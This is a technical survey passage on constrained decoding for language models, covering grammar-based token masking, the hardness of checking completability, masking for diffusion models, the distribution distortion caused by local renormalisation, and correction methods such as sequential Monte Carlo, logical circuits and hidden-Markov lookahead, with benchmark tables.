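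Lexers can also cause the opposite mistake. Most of them take the longest possible match. Such a lexer reads the two closing brackets in the Java type `List<List<T>>` as `>>`, the operator that shifts bits to the right, so a pruner built on it would reject valid code. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their tool has this limitation, and the Java grammar in their tests leaves out types of this kind. They suggest letting the lexer keep both readings until the parser can rule one out.

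### Preparing masks in advance

The language models that Park and colleagues tested have vocabularies of 32,000 to about 152,000 tokens, and the pruner has to check every token at every step. Much of this work does not depend on the text, so a program can do it beforehand.

Park and colleagues first compute which sequences of terminals each token could produce from each lexer state. Many tokens produce the same sequence, so the parser has fewer cases to examine. The program then classifies these sequences for each parser state. It always allows a sequence that the parser accepts with an empty stack, because the parser would also accept it with anything else underneath. It always rules out a sequence that the parser rejects even when the program ignores the stack. Only the remaining sequences need a check during generation, when the actual stack is available.

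They compared their tool, GreatGramma, with two others in early 2025. For a simplified Python grammar and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the times were:

| Tool | Preparation | Time per token for the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 4.9 seconds | 3,245 milliseconds |
| SynCode | 768 seconds | 62 milliseconds |
| GreatGramma | 35 seconds | 7 milliseconds |

Outlines did little in advance and tested each token during generation, which took more than three seconds per step. SynCode prepared tables for all terminal sequences up to a certain length, including many that no token can produce. Its masks also excluded some valid tokens in the test with the programming language Go. These tools have changed since, but the trade-off between preparation and running time remains.

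Hua and colleagues describe how several other engines divide the work. XGrammar compiles the grammar before generation, and Pre³ does the same for a class of grammars that a parser can follow without ambiguity. The llguidance engine stores the vocabulary as a prefix tree and runs an Earley parser along its branches, so it can check a beginning shared by several tokens once and reject all of them if it is invalid. XGrammar-2 reuses masks across related grammars and compiles parts of a grammar only when generation reaches them.

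Preparation is less useful when the rules change while the model is writing. A program may use only variables that it has declared, but a fixed grammar only requires some name to appear at a certain place. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on SQL queries with a grammar that accepted any column name. All 90 queries followed the grammar but referred to columns that did not exist. They solve this by inserting the list of available names into the grammar just before the model chooses one.

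Adding a rule halfway through can also change the correct parse of the earlier text. Hua and colleagues find the positions where an unfinished rule needed the kind of construct that the new rule defines, and they update only what follows from those positions. This cut the median update time to roughly a tenth of the time needed to parse everything again, and they prove that the result is the same.

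### Quick to check, hard to complete

A program can efficiently test whether a partial output has a valid completion when the constraint is an automaton or a context-free grammar, but not for constraints in general. For some constraints, this test is very hard even though checking a finished output is quick.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, use a construction that makes this clear. Each answer consists of a problem followed by a proposed solution, and the answer is valid if the solution is correct. Suppose the problem is a logical formula and the solution gives a value, true or false, to each of its variables. Take this formula:

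$$(A \lor B) \land (\lnot A \lor B) \land (A \lor \lnot B)$$

The formula $(A \lor B) \land (\lnot A \lor B) \land (A \lor \lnot B)$ requires that A or B is true, that A is false or B is true, and that A is true or B is false. If the model writes this formula, it can still produce a valid answer by making both variables true. A fourth clause, $(\lnot A \lor \lnot B)$, would require at least one of the two to be false. Each of the four combinations of values would then violate one clause, so no solution would exist and the prefix would be a dead end.

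Checking a finished answer takes one pass through the formula. But a prefix that contains a whole formula can be completed exactly when some values make the formula true. An exact pruner for this constraint would therefore have to solve the satisfiability problem (SAT) for every formula the model might write.

SAT is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Completability is therefore NP-hard too. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, because whether P equals NP is still an open question.

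Botta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a constraint that looks much simpler. The answer is a row of zeros and ones marking which items from a list to include, and it is valid if their weights add up to a given target. With weights of 3, 5, 9 and 14 and a target of 17, leaving out the 3 already rules out a valid answer, because no selection of the other weights adds up to 17. For small numbers, a pruner can list all the totals that are still possible, which amounts to backward reachability in an automaton whose states are running totals. If the weights have hundreds of digits, the list can become far too long, and the general problem is NP-hard.

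Botta and colleagues also note that generation is easy with a checker that can always tell correctly whether a prefix has a valid completion. For a row of $D$ zeros and ones, the program needs at most $2D$ checks. Since the whole task is NP-hard, the difficulty must lie in the checks. Pruning moves the search for a valid answer from the sampler into the pruner, and it saves time overall only if the pruner can exploit structure in the constraint.

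The difficulty of the test also has an upper limit. If answers have a limited length and are quick to check, a completion is a short proof that the prefix can be completed. A program can then always translate the test into a SAT formula, which is why the solver approach is so general. Van Krieken and colleagues add that complexity theory classes even one such test per step as easier than adding up the probabilities of all valid answers.

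NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and modern solvers handle many practical formulas easily. A system that has to respond in a fixed time still needs a plan for when the solver does not finish. Pruning is then no longer exact, because allowing the unresolved choice risks a dead end and forbidding it may lose valid answers.

### Answers with gaps

So far, the partial answer has been a prefix. With a diffusion language model, it can also have gaps in the middle, because the model starts with a row of empty positions, predicts probabilities for all of them at once, and fills in a few at each step, in any order. Ordinary parsers read from left to right and stop being useful at the first gap, because the meaning of later tokens depends on what fills the gap.

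A separate mask for each position does not guarantee valid output, because the model fills the positions independently. Dang and Ermon give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so both masks allow a full stop, and the model may write "..", which is not a number.

*Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Mündler and colleagues that tests whether the filled positions fit any text in the grammar. To keep the calculation manageable, that method lets each gap stand for any number of tokens. Suppose a model writing C code has produced `for ( _ )`, where the underscore is a gap of one token. A `for` statement needs two semicolons between its brackets, normally two tokens, so the gap is too short. The method still accepts the text because a longer gap would work. By ignoring gap length, it counts some impossible answers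 as completable, so the pruner allows dead ends.

Zhang and colleagues keep the length of each gap. When the model proposes a token, their system, LAVE, takes the text up to the last filled position and fills the gaps with tokens drawn from the model's predictions. It does this ten times and gives each result to an ordinary parser. If the parser finds at least one of the ten completable, LAVE accepts the proposed token. If not, the model has to propose another. After five failures in a row, LAVE returns to the last version of the text that passed the test and continues from there.

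The program accepts a token only when it has found a way to fill the gaps that the grammar allows. But it may wrongly reject a token, because ten samples can miss the right combination. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues took the beginnings of correct C++ programs and removed about a fifth of the tokens. Ten samples were enough to find a completable version of 98.1 percent of these texts with the model Dream-7B and 97.3 percent with LLaDA-8B. The test therefore wrongly rejects about 2 or 3 percent of such texts, a mild form of over-pruning.

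They then compared the share of outputs with valid syntax in five formats, including SMILES, a notation for molecules. One of the alternatives forces the diffusion model to write from left to right, so that an ordinary pruner works. These are the results for Dream-7B with one attempt per task:

| Method | JSON | C++ | Java | Go | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 86.8% | 76.2% | 69.5% | 64.6% | 74.0% |
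| Forced left to right | 96.8% | 83.1% | 84.8% | 78.4% | 93.1% |
| Mündler and colleagues | 94.9% | 87.6% | not tested | not tested | 95.1% |
| LAVE | 99.0% | 96.0% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 99.4% |

LAVE did best in every format but did not reach 100 percent in any. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors in Java mainly to the limit of 256 tokens per answer. Their test checks whether a text can be completed at some length and does not count the positions left after the last filled one, so it has the same weakness as the ordinary mask for prefixes. In one example, a model forced to write from left to right repeated the same `if` statement until it reached the limit. LAVE also raised the share of C++ programs that passed their tests from 25.6 to 33.5 percent.

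Dang and Ermon fully guarantee valid output when a finite automaton can express the constraint. At each step, their program draws a complete text from the model's predictions, restricted to texts that the automaton accepts. It keeps the tokens at a few positions, empties the rest and repeats with new predictions. The tokens it keeps always have a completion, because they come from a valid text of the right length. An induction like the one for prefixes then shows that the final text is valid.

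Drawing such a text requires a weighted version of backward reachability. For each position and state, the program computes the total probability of all ways to reach acceptance from there, whereas the unweighted version records only whether one exists. Going through the positions one by one at every diffusion step would be slow, so Dang and Ermon's program first chooses the state in the middle of the text. Once that state is fixed, the two halves are independent, and the program can divide each again in parallel. A text of 256 tokens needs eight rounds of halving.

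On BFCL-Live, a function-calling benchmark, this raised the accuracy of Dream-7B from 63.9 to 71.5 percent when the program always took the most probable option. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 22.3 to 69.0 percent. Running time increased by less than 5 percent.

Unlike LAVE, the method does not handle context-free grammars directly. However, brackets in a text of fixed length can only be nested to a certain depth, so an automaton can in principle cover these grammars too, given enough memory for its states.

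## What renormalisation preserves and what it distorts

A mask determines which options remain, but not how probable each should be. The usual way to set the probabilities is local renormalisation, which divides the probability of each allowed option by $Z_i$, the total probability of all allowed options at that step. With an exact pruner, this keeps every output valid but usually changes their relative probabilities, sometimes drastically.

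### What happens at a single step

The new probabilities at a step sum to one whenever $Z_i$ is positive. The same is true of the probabilities of complete answers. Among answers that differ only in the last choice, the last factors sum to one and drop out of the total. Repeating this for each earlier choice, back to the root, leaves a total of one.

If a pruner lets some walks reach dead ends, where $Z_i$ is 0 and rescaling is undefined, the probabilities of all finished answers add up to less than one. The shortfall is the probability of reaching a dead end.

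Many programs apply the mask to the scores instead. They set the score of each forbidden option to minus infinity before the softmax, which is how *Attention Meets Reachability* defines masking. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, forbidden options get zero probability, and the result is the same as rescaling after the softmax. Other programs use a large negative number, such as the −100,000,000 in Huang and Ontañón's example. If the mask forbids every option, minus infinity makes the softmax divide zero by zero, which produces an error value that the program can detect. With −100,000,000, all scores are equal, so the softmax returns a uniform distribution over forbidden options and the sampler continues with an invalid choice.

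Within one step, local renormalisation preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed options. It divides each probability by the same number, so an option that was three times as likely as another stays three times as likely. The ranking doesn't change either, so a program that always takes the most probable allowed option doesn't need to renormalise.

Such a program can still miss the most probable valid answer. Suppose two digits have to sum to 13. The network gives the first image 0.55 for 9 and 0.45 for 5, and the second image 0.5 for 8 and 0.1 for 4. The program takes 9 because it is more probable than 5, and then has to take 4 to reach 13. Without pruning, (9, 4) has a probability of 0.055 and (5, 8) has a probability of 0.225. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy prove that finding the most probable complete text is NP-hard in general, even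 without constraints.

### One divisor or many

The divisors multiply over a whole walk, so pruning gives a valid answer $w$ the probability $q(w) = p(w) / (Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n)$. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for language models and concludes that pruning never makes a valid correct answer less likely. But this compares pruning only with a free walk, and doesn't show whether the correct answer gets as large a share of the valid outputs as the network's own probabilities would give it.

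Rejection sampling does preserve those shares, because it divides the probability of every valid answer by the same constant $Z$, the probability that a free walk ends in a valid answer. The result, $p^*(w) = p(w)/Z$, is the target distribution. Dividing $q(w)$ by $p^*(w)$ gives the distortion for each valid answer:

$$\frac{q(w)}{p^*(w)} = \frac{Z}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

Pruning makes an answer too common if the product along its path is smaller than $Z$, and too rare if the product is larger. Multiplying $q(w)$ by the product gives $p(w)$, and the $p(w)$ of all valid answers add up to $Z$, so $Z$ is the average of the product over the pruned sampler's outputs. If the product is the same for every valid answer, it therefore equals $Z$, and the two distributions are identical. If it varies, some answers are too common and others too rare.

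The product of the probabilities that the mask leaves at each step is sometimes the same on every path. If a network gives all ten digits the same probability for both images, pruning for a sum of 13 allows six first digits and then exactly one second digit. The product is always 0.6 × 0.1, and each of the six valid pairs has probability 1/6 under both the pruned sampler and the network's distribution conditioned on the sum. The product is also constant when neighbouring letters must differ and all letters are equally likely, because the mask removes one letter at every step after the first. A trained network's probabilities vary from path to path, so the products will normally differ.

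### The second image loses its vote

Suppose a network predicts the digits in two images independently. It gives the first image probabilities of 0.6 for 5, 0.3 for 3 and 0.1 for 9, and the second image 0.5 for 8, 0.4 for 3 and 0.1 for 4. The digits must sum to 13, so the only valid pairs with positive probability are (5, 8) and (9, 4).

| Answer | Free walk | $Z_1$ | $Z_2$ | Pruning | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
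| (5, 8) | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.968 |
| (9, 4) | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.032 |

The network assigns low probability to a 9 in the first image and to a 4 in the second, so the odds of (5, 8) over (9, 4) are 30 to 1. Pruning reduces them to 6 to 1, the odds for the first image alone, because the first digit determines the second.

The result also depends on the order of the choices. If the program reads the second image first, it chooses between 8 and 4 at odds of 5 to 1, so the probability of (5, 8) is 0.833 instead of 0.857. The target distribution is the same in either order.

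Instead of applying the mask to such beliefs directly, A-NeSI trains a separate network that receives the beliefs and the sum and predicts the digits one by one. Van Krieken and colleagues use a training loss that is lowest when this network reproduces the target distribution. A perfectly trained network would give 5 a probability of 0.968 at the first step and give forbidden digits no probability. Every $Z_i$ would then be 1, and pruning would change nothing. In practice, the size of the distortion depends on how far the network is from the target distribution.

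### One string that takes half the probability

The distortion can be much larger when some choices leave far fewer valid completions than others. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A valid answer is either 00000 or any five-bit string that begins with 1, so there are 17 valid strings. The model picks each bit with even odds, so every five-bit string has a probability of 1/32, and the target distribution gives each valid string a probability of 1/17.

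At the first step, both bits are allowed and the mask changes nothing. If the first bit is 0, which happens half the time, the mask forces four more zeros. Each of these four steps has a $Z_i$ of 1/2, so their product is 1/16, and dividing by it raises the probability of 00000 from 1/32 to 1/2. If the first bit is 1, the mask forbids nothing, and each of the other 16 valid strings keeps its probability of 1/32. Pruning therefore makes 00000 more than eight times as likely as it should be and cuts every other valid string to about half its correct probability.

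The distortion grows with string length. With 20 bits and the same rule, the string of zeros is still sampled with probability 1/2, although its target probability is 1/524,289.

A better mask wouldn't help, because the pruner in this example is already exact and no walk gets stuck. The error arises at the first step, where the mask has nothing to remove but the two options should have very different probabilities.

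### Weighting each choice by its completion mass

To sample from the target distribution step by step, the program also needs the completion mass for each option. The completion mass $h(w_{1:i})$ is the probability that the model, continuing freely from the partial answer $w_{1:i}$, ends in a valid answer. It is 1 for a complete valid answer, 0 for a complete invalid one, and $Z$ for the empty answer.

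Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next choice on the condition that the finished answer is valid:

$$p^*(j \mid w_{1:i-1}) = \frac{p(j \mid w_{1:i-1}) \, h(w_{1:i-1}, j)}{h(w_{1:i-1})}$$

The numerator is the probability of choosing $j$ and then ending in a valid answer. The denominator is the sum of these numerators over all $j$, so the new probabilities also sum to one. When we multiply them along the path to a valid answer, each denominator cancels the $h$ in the numerator before it. The first denominator is $Z$ and the last $h$ is 1, so the product is $p(w)/Z$, which is the target. Probability theorists call this kind of reweighting a Doob h-transform.

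In the digit example, the completion mass is 0.5 after a 5, because the second digit must be 8, and 0.1 after a 9. The weights for the first digit are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which rescale to 0.968 and 0.032. In the five-bit example, the completion mass is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the first bit should be 0 in only one of every 17 samples on average.

If every option has positive probability, an exact mask records only whether the completion mass is above zero, so an entry is 1 whether the mass is 0.9 or one in a billion. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that pruning gives the right probabilities at a step exactly when all allowed choices have the same completion mass. When the masses differ, the odds between two choices are wrong by the ratio of their masses, which is 5 in the digit example and 16 in the five-bit one.

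Completion mass can be low for reasons other than a shortage of valid answers. In another example from *Attention Meets Reachability*, only the texts "a" and "ba" are valid. The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4. After an initial "a", it stops with probability 0.1. After an initial "b", it writes "a" with probability 0.01 and then always stops. Each first letter has exactly one valid completion, so the mask allows both letters and then forces the completion. Pruning therefore produces "ba" 40 percent of the time. Without pruning, the model would write "a" with probability 0.06 and "ba" with probability 0.004, so "ba" should make up only 6.25 percent of valid outputs.

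### How large the distortion is in practice

Several researchers measure the gap by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is 0.11 in the digit example and 0.44 in the five-bit example.

In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the distribution that pruning produces and the target distribution for the language model Qwen3-8B. They used JSON formats with only 3 to 24 valid texts so that they could compute the target exactly, and the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For balanced brackets, nested at most three deep and at most 16 characters long, it was 0.996, so the two distributions barely overlapped.

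Without pruning, the model would produce a valid bracket string about once in ten million attempts. The target distribution therefore describes its behaviour in an extremely rare case, and it is doubtful that this is reliable evidence of the model's preferences.

With a simpler model, in which brackets were more probable, the distance was still 0.42. Pruned strings were also about twice as long as they should have been, averaging 5.9 characters instead of 2.8. An opening bracket requires a closing one later, which lowers the completion mass, but the mask does not account for this reduction until the string approaches a limit.

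Özgü and colleagues tested a more practical setting, in which Mistral-7B wrote formulas for 14 small grammars from a program-synthesis benchmark. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities and is 0 when they agree. For ordinary pruning it ranged from 0.006 to 0.522, so some grammars caused almost no distortion. These figures may be too low, because the comparison included only valid texts that appeared among 1,000 free samples. This leaves out any probability that pruning moves to valid texts the model would hardly ever write, as happened with 00000 and "ba".

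The distortion also persists under speculative decoding, a popular way of speeding up language models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them by a rule that leaves the large model's distribution unchanged. Nie and colleagues prove that the standard way of combining speculative decoding with pruning reproduces the locally renormalised distribution rather than the target distribution. In 33 combinations of models and constraints, the sampled outputs matched the locally renormalised distribution to within a total variation distance of 0.007.

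### Why the exact correction is hard to compute

The correction has a short formula but is hard to compute, because a completion mass is a sum over all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. Pachet and Roy prove that no general shortcut is likely to exist, even for a constraint as simple as a fixed length.

Computing the total probability of all texts of exactly $L$ tokens is #P-hard. The class #P contains the counting versions of problems in NP, where the task is to find how many solutions exist rather than whether any do. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count also shows whether there are any solutions.

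The proof turns a logical formula with $m$ variables into a model. The model first writes $m$ bits, each with even odds, and these stand for the values of the variables. It then checks whether the values make the formula true. If they do, it writes the end marker, so the text has $m+1$ tokens. If they don't, it writes a filler symbol first, and the text has $m+2$. Each next-token probability is quick to compute, because checking a formula for given values is easy. The probability that the text has exactly $m+1$ tokens is

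$$Z = \frac{\text{number of assignments that make the formula true}}{2^m}$$

Anyone who could compute $Z$ quickly could therefore count the solutions of any formula. The formula $(A \lor B) \land (\lnot A \lor B) \land (A \lor \lnot B)$ is true only if A and B are both true, so its $Z$ is 1/4.

The mask for this constraint is trivial to compute, since the pruner only has to count tokens. All the difficulty lies in the model, whereas in the previous section's satisfiability example the constraint itself was hard.

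The proof uses probabilities of exactly 0, which a softmax with finite scores cannot produce. It still works if the model instead writes the end marker with probability 0.01 after values that make the formula false, because one can still work out the number of solutions from $Z$. For the formula above, a pruner that requires three tokens lets the model write any two bits and then forces the end marker, so each of the four assignments gets probability 1/4. The target distribution gives the one correct assignment 0.97. To match it, the sampler would have to favour the correct first bit before generating the second.

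The theorem concerns computing $Z$, and rejection sampling draws from the target without computing it. But in Pachet and Roy's original construction, a single sample of the required length is a solution to the formula, so a method that was always fast and exact would solve the satisfiability problem. Rejection sampling may need up to $2^m$ attempts on average when the formula has a solution.

Other simple requests run into the same obstacle. Pachet and Roy extend the result to lines with a fixed number of syllables by treating every token as one syllable. They also extend it to filling a gap before a given ending. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has to end in the word "love". Finding the probability of this ending would require adding up the probabilities of all the texts that could come before it.

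### Which cases stay tractable

A fixed beginning is easy for any model because the program can start from it. A short list of valid answers is also easy because the program can compute each answer's probability and add them up. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid texts.

Beyond such cases, exact correction requires both the model and the constraint to have a simple structure. In a Markov model, the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous symbols. If that number is one and the constraint is a deterministic automaton, the completion mass depends only on the position, the last symbol and the automaton's state. For 1,000 positions, 50 symbols and 10 states, the program needs at most 500,000 numbers, which it can compute by working backwards from the end. A language model's next token can depend on the whole prefix, so two prefixes with the same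 length, last token and automaton state can have different completion masses. Nie and colleagues list automata among the constraints for which exact correction is possible, but this also requires a simple model, because a fixed length is an automaton constraint.

The automaton has to be deterministic because the backward calculation adds up paths. In a nondeterministic automaton, several paths can accept the same text, and the calculation counts the text once for each path. This doesn't matter for a mask, which depends only on whether a path exists. Rivaud and Pachet (2018), in *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints*, prove that exact counting is #P-complete for nondeterministic automata. They also find that the calculation for a Markov model takes time proportional to the cube of the text's length when the grammar gives every text only one parse, but is #P-complete when the grammar is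 ambiguous. Nie and colleagues show that the calculation for general context-free grammars remains #P-hard even when the model makes every token equally likely.

This creates a trade-off, because the nondeterministic automata that kept masks compact for function calls and SQL are unsuitable for exact correction. Dang and colleagues show that combining a deterministic automaton with a hidden Markov model, a simple model in which an unobserved state determines the probabilities of the symbols, gives exactly the hidden Markov model's target distribution. Using a nondeterministic automaton also multiplies each text's probability by its number of accepting paths.

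Independent choices are the simplest case. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) notes that handling a rule such as "exactly $k$ of $n$ options are true" then takes quadratic time, even though a huge number of answers may satisfy it. Dang and Ermon use this independence in their method for diffusion models, which fills all positions from separate predictions. They prove that each text it draws exactly follows the target distribution for that step's predictions.

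Van Krieken and colleagues point out that even for independent beliefs, adding up the probabilities of all valid answers is #P-hard in general, because the constraint can be arbitrarily complicated. They developed A-NeSI to approximate this sum. For two 15-digit numbers with a given sum, they estimate that exact inference would mean going through about $10^{15}$ combinations. That figure applies to listing the combinations one by one, which the structure of addition makes unnecessary. A program that works from right to left, taking one digit from each number at a time, only has to keep track of whether there is a carry. With 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries at each of 15 positions, it can find the exact total probability in about 3,000 steps.

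## Methods that recover the model's own distribution over valid answers

An exact mask guarantees valid answers. To produce them in the model's own proportions, a program also has to account for completion mass, the probability that the model would finish a partial answer validly. The program can compute completion mass exactly if the output distribution is simple enough. For a language model, it has to estimate completion mass, or draw several answers and correct their proportions afterwards.

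### Rejection sampling with a limit

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the model's distribution over valid answers without estimating completion mass, so Dang and colleagues use it as the standard for judging faster methods. If 90 percent of unconstrained answers are valid, rejection sampling needs about 1.1 attempts on average, so a more complicated method is hardly worth using.

When valid answers are rare, a program needs a limit on the number of attempts. If one unconstrained answer in a hundred is valid and the program stops after 100 attempts, it returns nothing in 37 percent of cases. The answers it does return still follow the target distribution.

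### Exact totals from logical circuits

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduces SPL, which replaces the last layer of a neural network and computes the total probability of all valid answers without listing them. SPL represents the constraint as a logical circuit, a diagram of additions and multiplications.

One of their examples is a classifier with the labels "cat", "dog" and "animal", where anything labelled a cat or a dog must also be labelled an animal. Suppose the network gives these labels independent probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. If "animal" is true, the other two labels can take any value, so their probabilities add up to 1. If "animal" is false, both must be false. The total probability of the valid answers is therefore

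$$Z = 0.8 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.87$$

To draw a valid answer, the program goes through the circuit from the top. It sets "animal" to true with probability 0.80 / 0.87, or about 0.92, and then chooses the other labels within the chosen branch. The draws follow the target distribution exactly. With 100 kinds of animal instead of two, there would be $2^{100} + 1$ valid answers, but the circuit would need only one addition and about 200 multiplications.

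Two properties of the circuit make the calculation correct. The branches of the addition exclude each other, so the circuit counts every valid answer once. The factors of each multiplication involve different labels, so the program can add up the possibilities for each label separately.

SPL does not need the labels to be independent. The network can supply the parameters of a second circuit, which represents a distribution $q$ in which labels depend on one another. The layer then multiplies the two circuits and divides by the total:

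$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, c(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\, c(x, y')}$$

If both circuits split the labels in compatible ways, this takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. The probabilities are exact, and the network can train on them directly. Finding the most probable answer is harder, and for some circuits Ahmed and colleagues use a quick approximation.

On *Warcraft* maps of 12 by 12 tiles, all of SPL's routes were valid, compared with 56.9 percent for the same network with an ordinary last layer. SPL also raised the share of routes that exactly matched the reference from 55.0 to 78.2 percent.

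The main drawback is the size of the circuit, which can grow exponentially with the problem. Konathala and colleagues gave each method five seconds per training example. SPL handled sums of two digits within that limit but timed out on sums of 16 digits. It also timed out on 12-by-12 *Warcraft* maps, which it had managed in 2022. Konathala and colleagues described a route as a sequence of steps, whereas Ahmed and colleagues marked the tiles on it, so the difference may come partly from how each group wrote the constraint.

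SPL also requires the model's distribution itself to be a circuit of manageable size. This rules out applying it directly to a language model.

### Weighting pruned samples

A program can also correct the proportions after pruning, using importance resampling. Pruning multiplies the probability of a valid answer by $1/(Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n)$, and the program has already computed every $Z_i$ for rescaling. It can therefore draw several pruned answers, give each one the weight $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$, and pick one with probability proportional to its weight.

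In the example with five bits, where either every bit is 0 or the first bit is 1, pruning produces 00000 half the time. This string has a weight of 1/16, and all others have a weight of 1. The correction improves as the program draws more strings to choose from:

| Strings drawn | Probability of returning 00000 |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary pruning) | 50.0% |
| 4 | 12.9% |
| 16 | 6.6% |
| Target distribution | 5.9% |

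The error is largest when all the sampled strings are the same. With four draws, all of them are 00000 with probability 1/16, and weighting then cannot shift any probability to other strings.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation, so the program doesn't have to finish answers it will probably discard. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, called particles, and repeats three steps. First, it extends every particle by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution such as the pruned model, and then it computes a weight for each particle. Finally, it draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, so some particles disappear and others are copied.

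Dang and colleagues write the weight at step $t$ as

$$\frac{\phi(w_{1:t})}{\phi(w_{1:t-1})\, q(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1})}$$

Here $q$ is the proposal distribution and $\phi$, called the potential, is a score for partial answers. For complete answers, the potential must be proportional to the target distribution. If the potential is the model's own probability and the proposal is the pruned model, the weight is $Z_t$. With many particles in the five-bit example, the share that starts with 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17, the correct value.

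The method reaches the target distribution only as the number of particles goes to infinity. Its weights can also change too late to help. If the only rule is that a text must end in a certain word, the mask removes nothing until the last token, so all weights stay at 1 until then. By then, the program can only choose among texts it wrote without regard to the ending.

### Repairing a free draft with a circuit

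*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduces Gen-C, which combines weights with circuits. The language model first writes a draft $u$ without constraints. For every position, the program then computes how probable each token would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same. It treats the positions as independent, which lets a circuit draw a valid text $v$ close to the draft.

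This gives a valid text but not the right proportions, so the program repeats the procedure and picks a result according to the weights

$$\frac{p(v)\, r_v(u)}{p(u)\, r_u(v \mid c)}$$

The denominator is the probability of writing the draft $u$ and then turning it into $v$. The term $r_v(u)$ is the probability of the reverse step, from $v$ to $u$, without the constraint. As with other weighted methods, every result is valid, but the distribution is exact only in the limit of many samples.

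The position-by-position probabilities take a lot of computation because the published algorithm evaluates every text that differs from the draft in one token. For a draft of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that would be about 2.6 million texts.

The proportions can matter even when the constraint is simple. In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues banned a list of offensive words from the output of Llama3-8B and rated the results with an automated classifier. For prompts that were already toxic, the chance of at least one toxic completion in several attempts was 38.3 percent without the ban. Masking the words at each step reduced it to 32.4 percent, and Gen-C reduced it to 28.0 percent, with equally fluent text by their measure. Both methods banned the same words, but a mask only acts once the sentence has reached a banned word, and by then the rest of the sentence may already be hostile.

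Gen-C also solved every sudoku in a test with ten empty cells per puzzle. This is weaker evidence for the correction, because a proper sudoku has only one valid solution, which any exact pruner would also have found.

### Looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

A program can estimate completion mass with a simpler model that approximates the language model. Dang and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, whose future output depends only on its current hidden state. The program can therefore work backwards from the end to compute the probability of finishing with a valid text from each combination of hidden state and position in the constraint's automaton.

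Drawing two million samples from the language model took about two hours on an H100 graphics processor, and training the imitation on them took another 0.2 to 3 hours. The same imitation can be used for several constraints because the program combines it with each automaton separately.

At every step, the program mixes the two models:

$$q(j) \propto p(j)^{a} \, r(j)^{1-a}$$

Here $p(j)$ is the language model's probability for token $j$, and $r(j)$ is the hidden Markov model's probability for it given that the finished text is valid. The exponent $a$ is set between 0 and 1. Any token that makes a valid ending impossible has $r(j) = 0$, so the output is always valid and within the length limit.

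Even if the imitation is perfect, the mixture only partly corrects the model's probabilities. With a perfect imitation, $r(j)$ is proportional to $p(j)$ times the completion mass, so $q(j)$ is proportional to $p(j)$ times the completion mass to the power $1-a$. With $a = 0.5$, one in five samples in the five-bit example would start with 0, when the correct rate is one in 17. A smaller $a$ would reduce this error but would rely more on the cruder model's choice of words. Dang and colleagues therefore use the mixture as the proposal in sequential Monte Carlo, where the weights correct the remaining error. They can also include the estimated completion mass in the potential, so that the weights favour texts likely to have a valid completion before the mask removes anything.

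They tested the proposals on 500 questions from Spider, a benchmark in which a model translates questions into SQL. An answer counts as correct if the query returns the same result as the reference query. The language model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Budget-aware mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
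| Hidden Markov lookahead | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With a single particle, the weights have no effect, and lookahead was 3.6 points worse than the ordinary mask. With eight particles, it was 1.9 points better, or about ten questions out of 500, but the budget-aware mask was nearly as good as lookahead. Going from one particle to eight made a much larger difference than the choice of proposal.

Lookahead is also slow. On the function-calling task, the ordinary mask slowed generation by a factor of 1.08, and the budget-aware mask by hardly more. Lookahead slowed it by a factor of 3.1 with a hidden Markov model of 1,024 states and 10.2 with one of 16,384. With many particles, the larger hidden Markov model had little advantage over the smaller one. With 16 particles and JSON output, accuracy was 71.6 percent with the larger model, 71.5 with the smaller one and 69.7 with the ordinary mask.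 For a similar task, the budget-aware mask with several particles seems the better first choice, and lookahead is worth testing if you can use more than one particle but only a few.

### Learning from failed continuations

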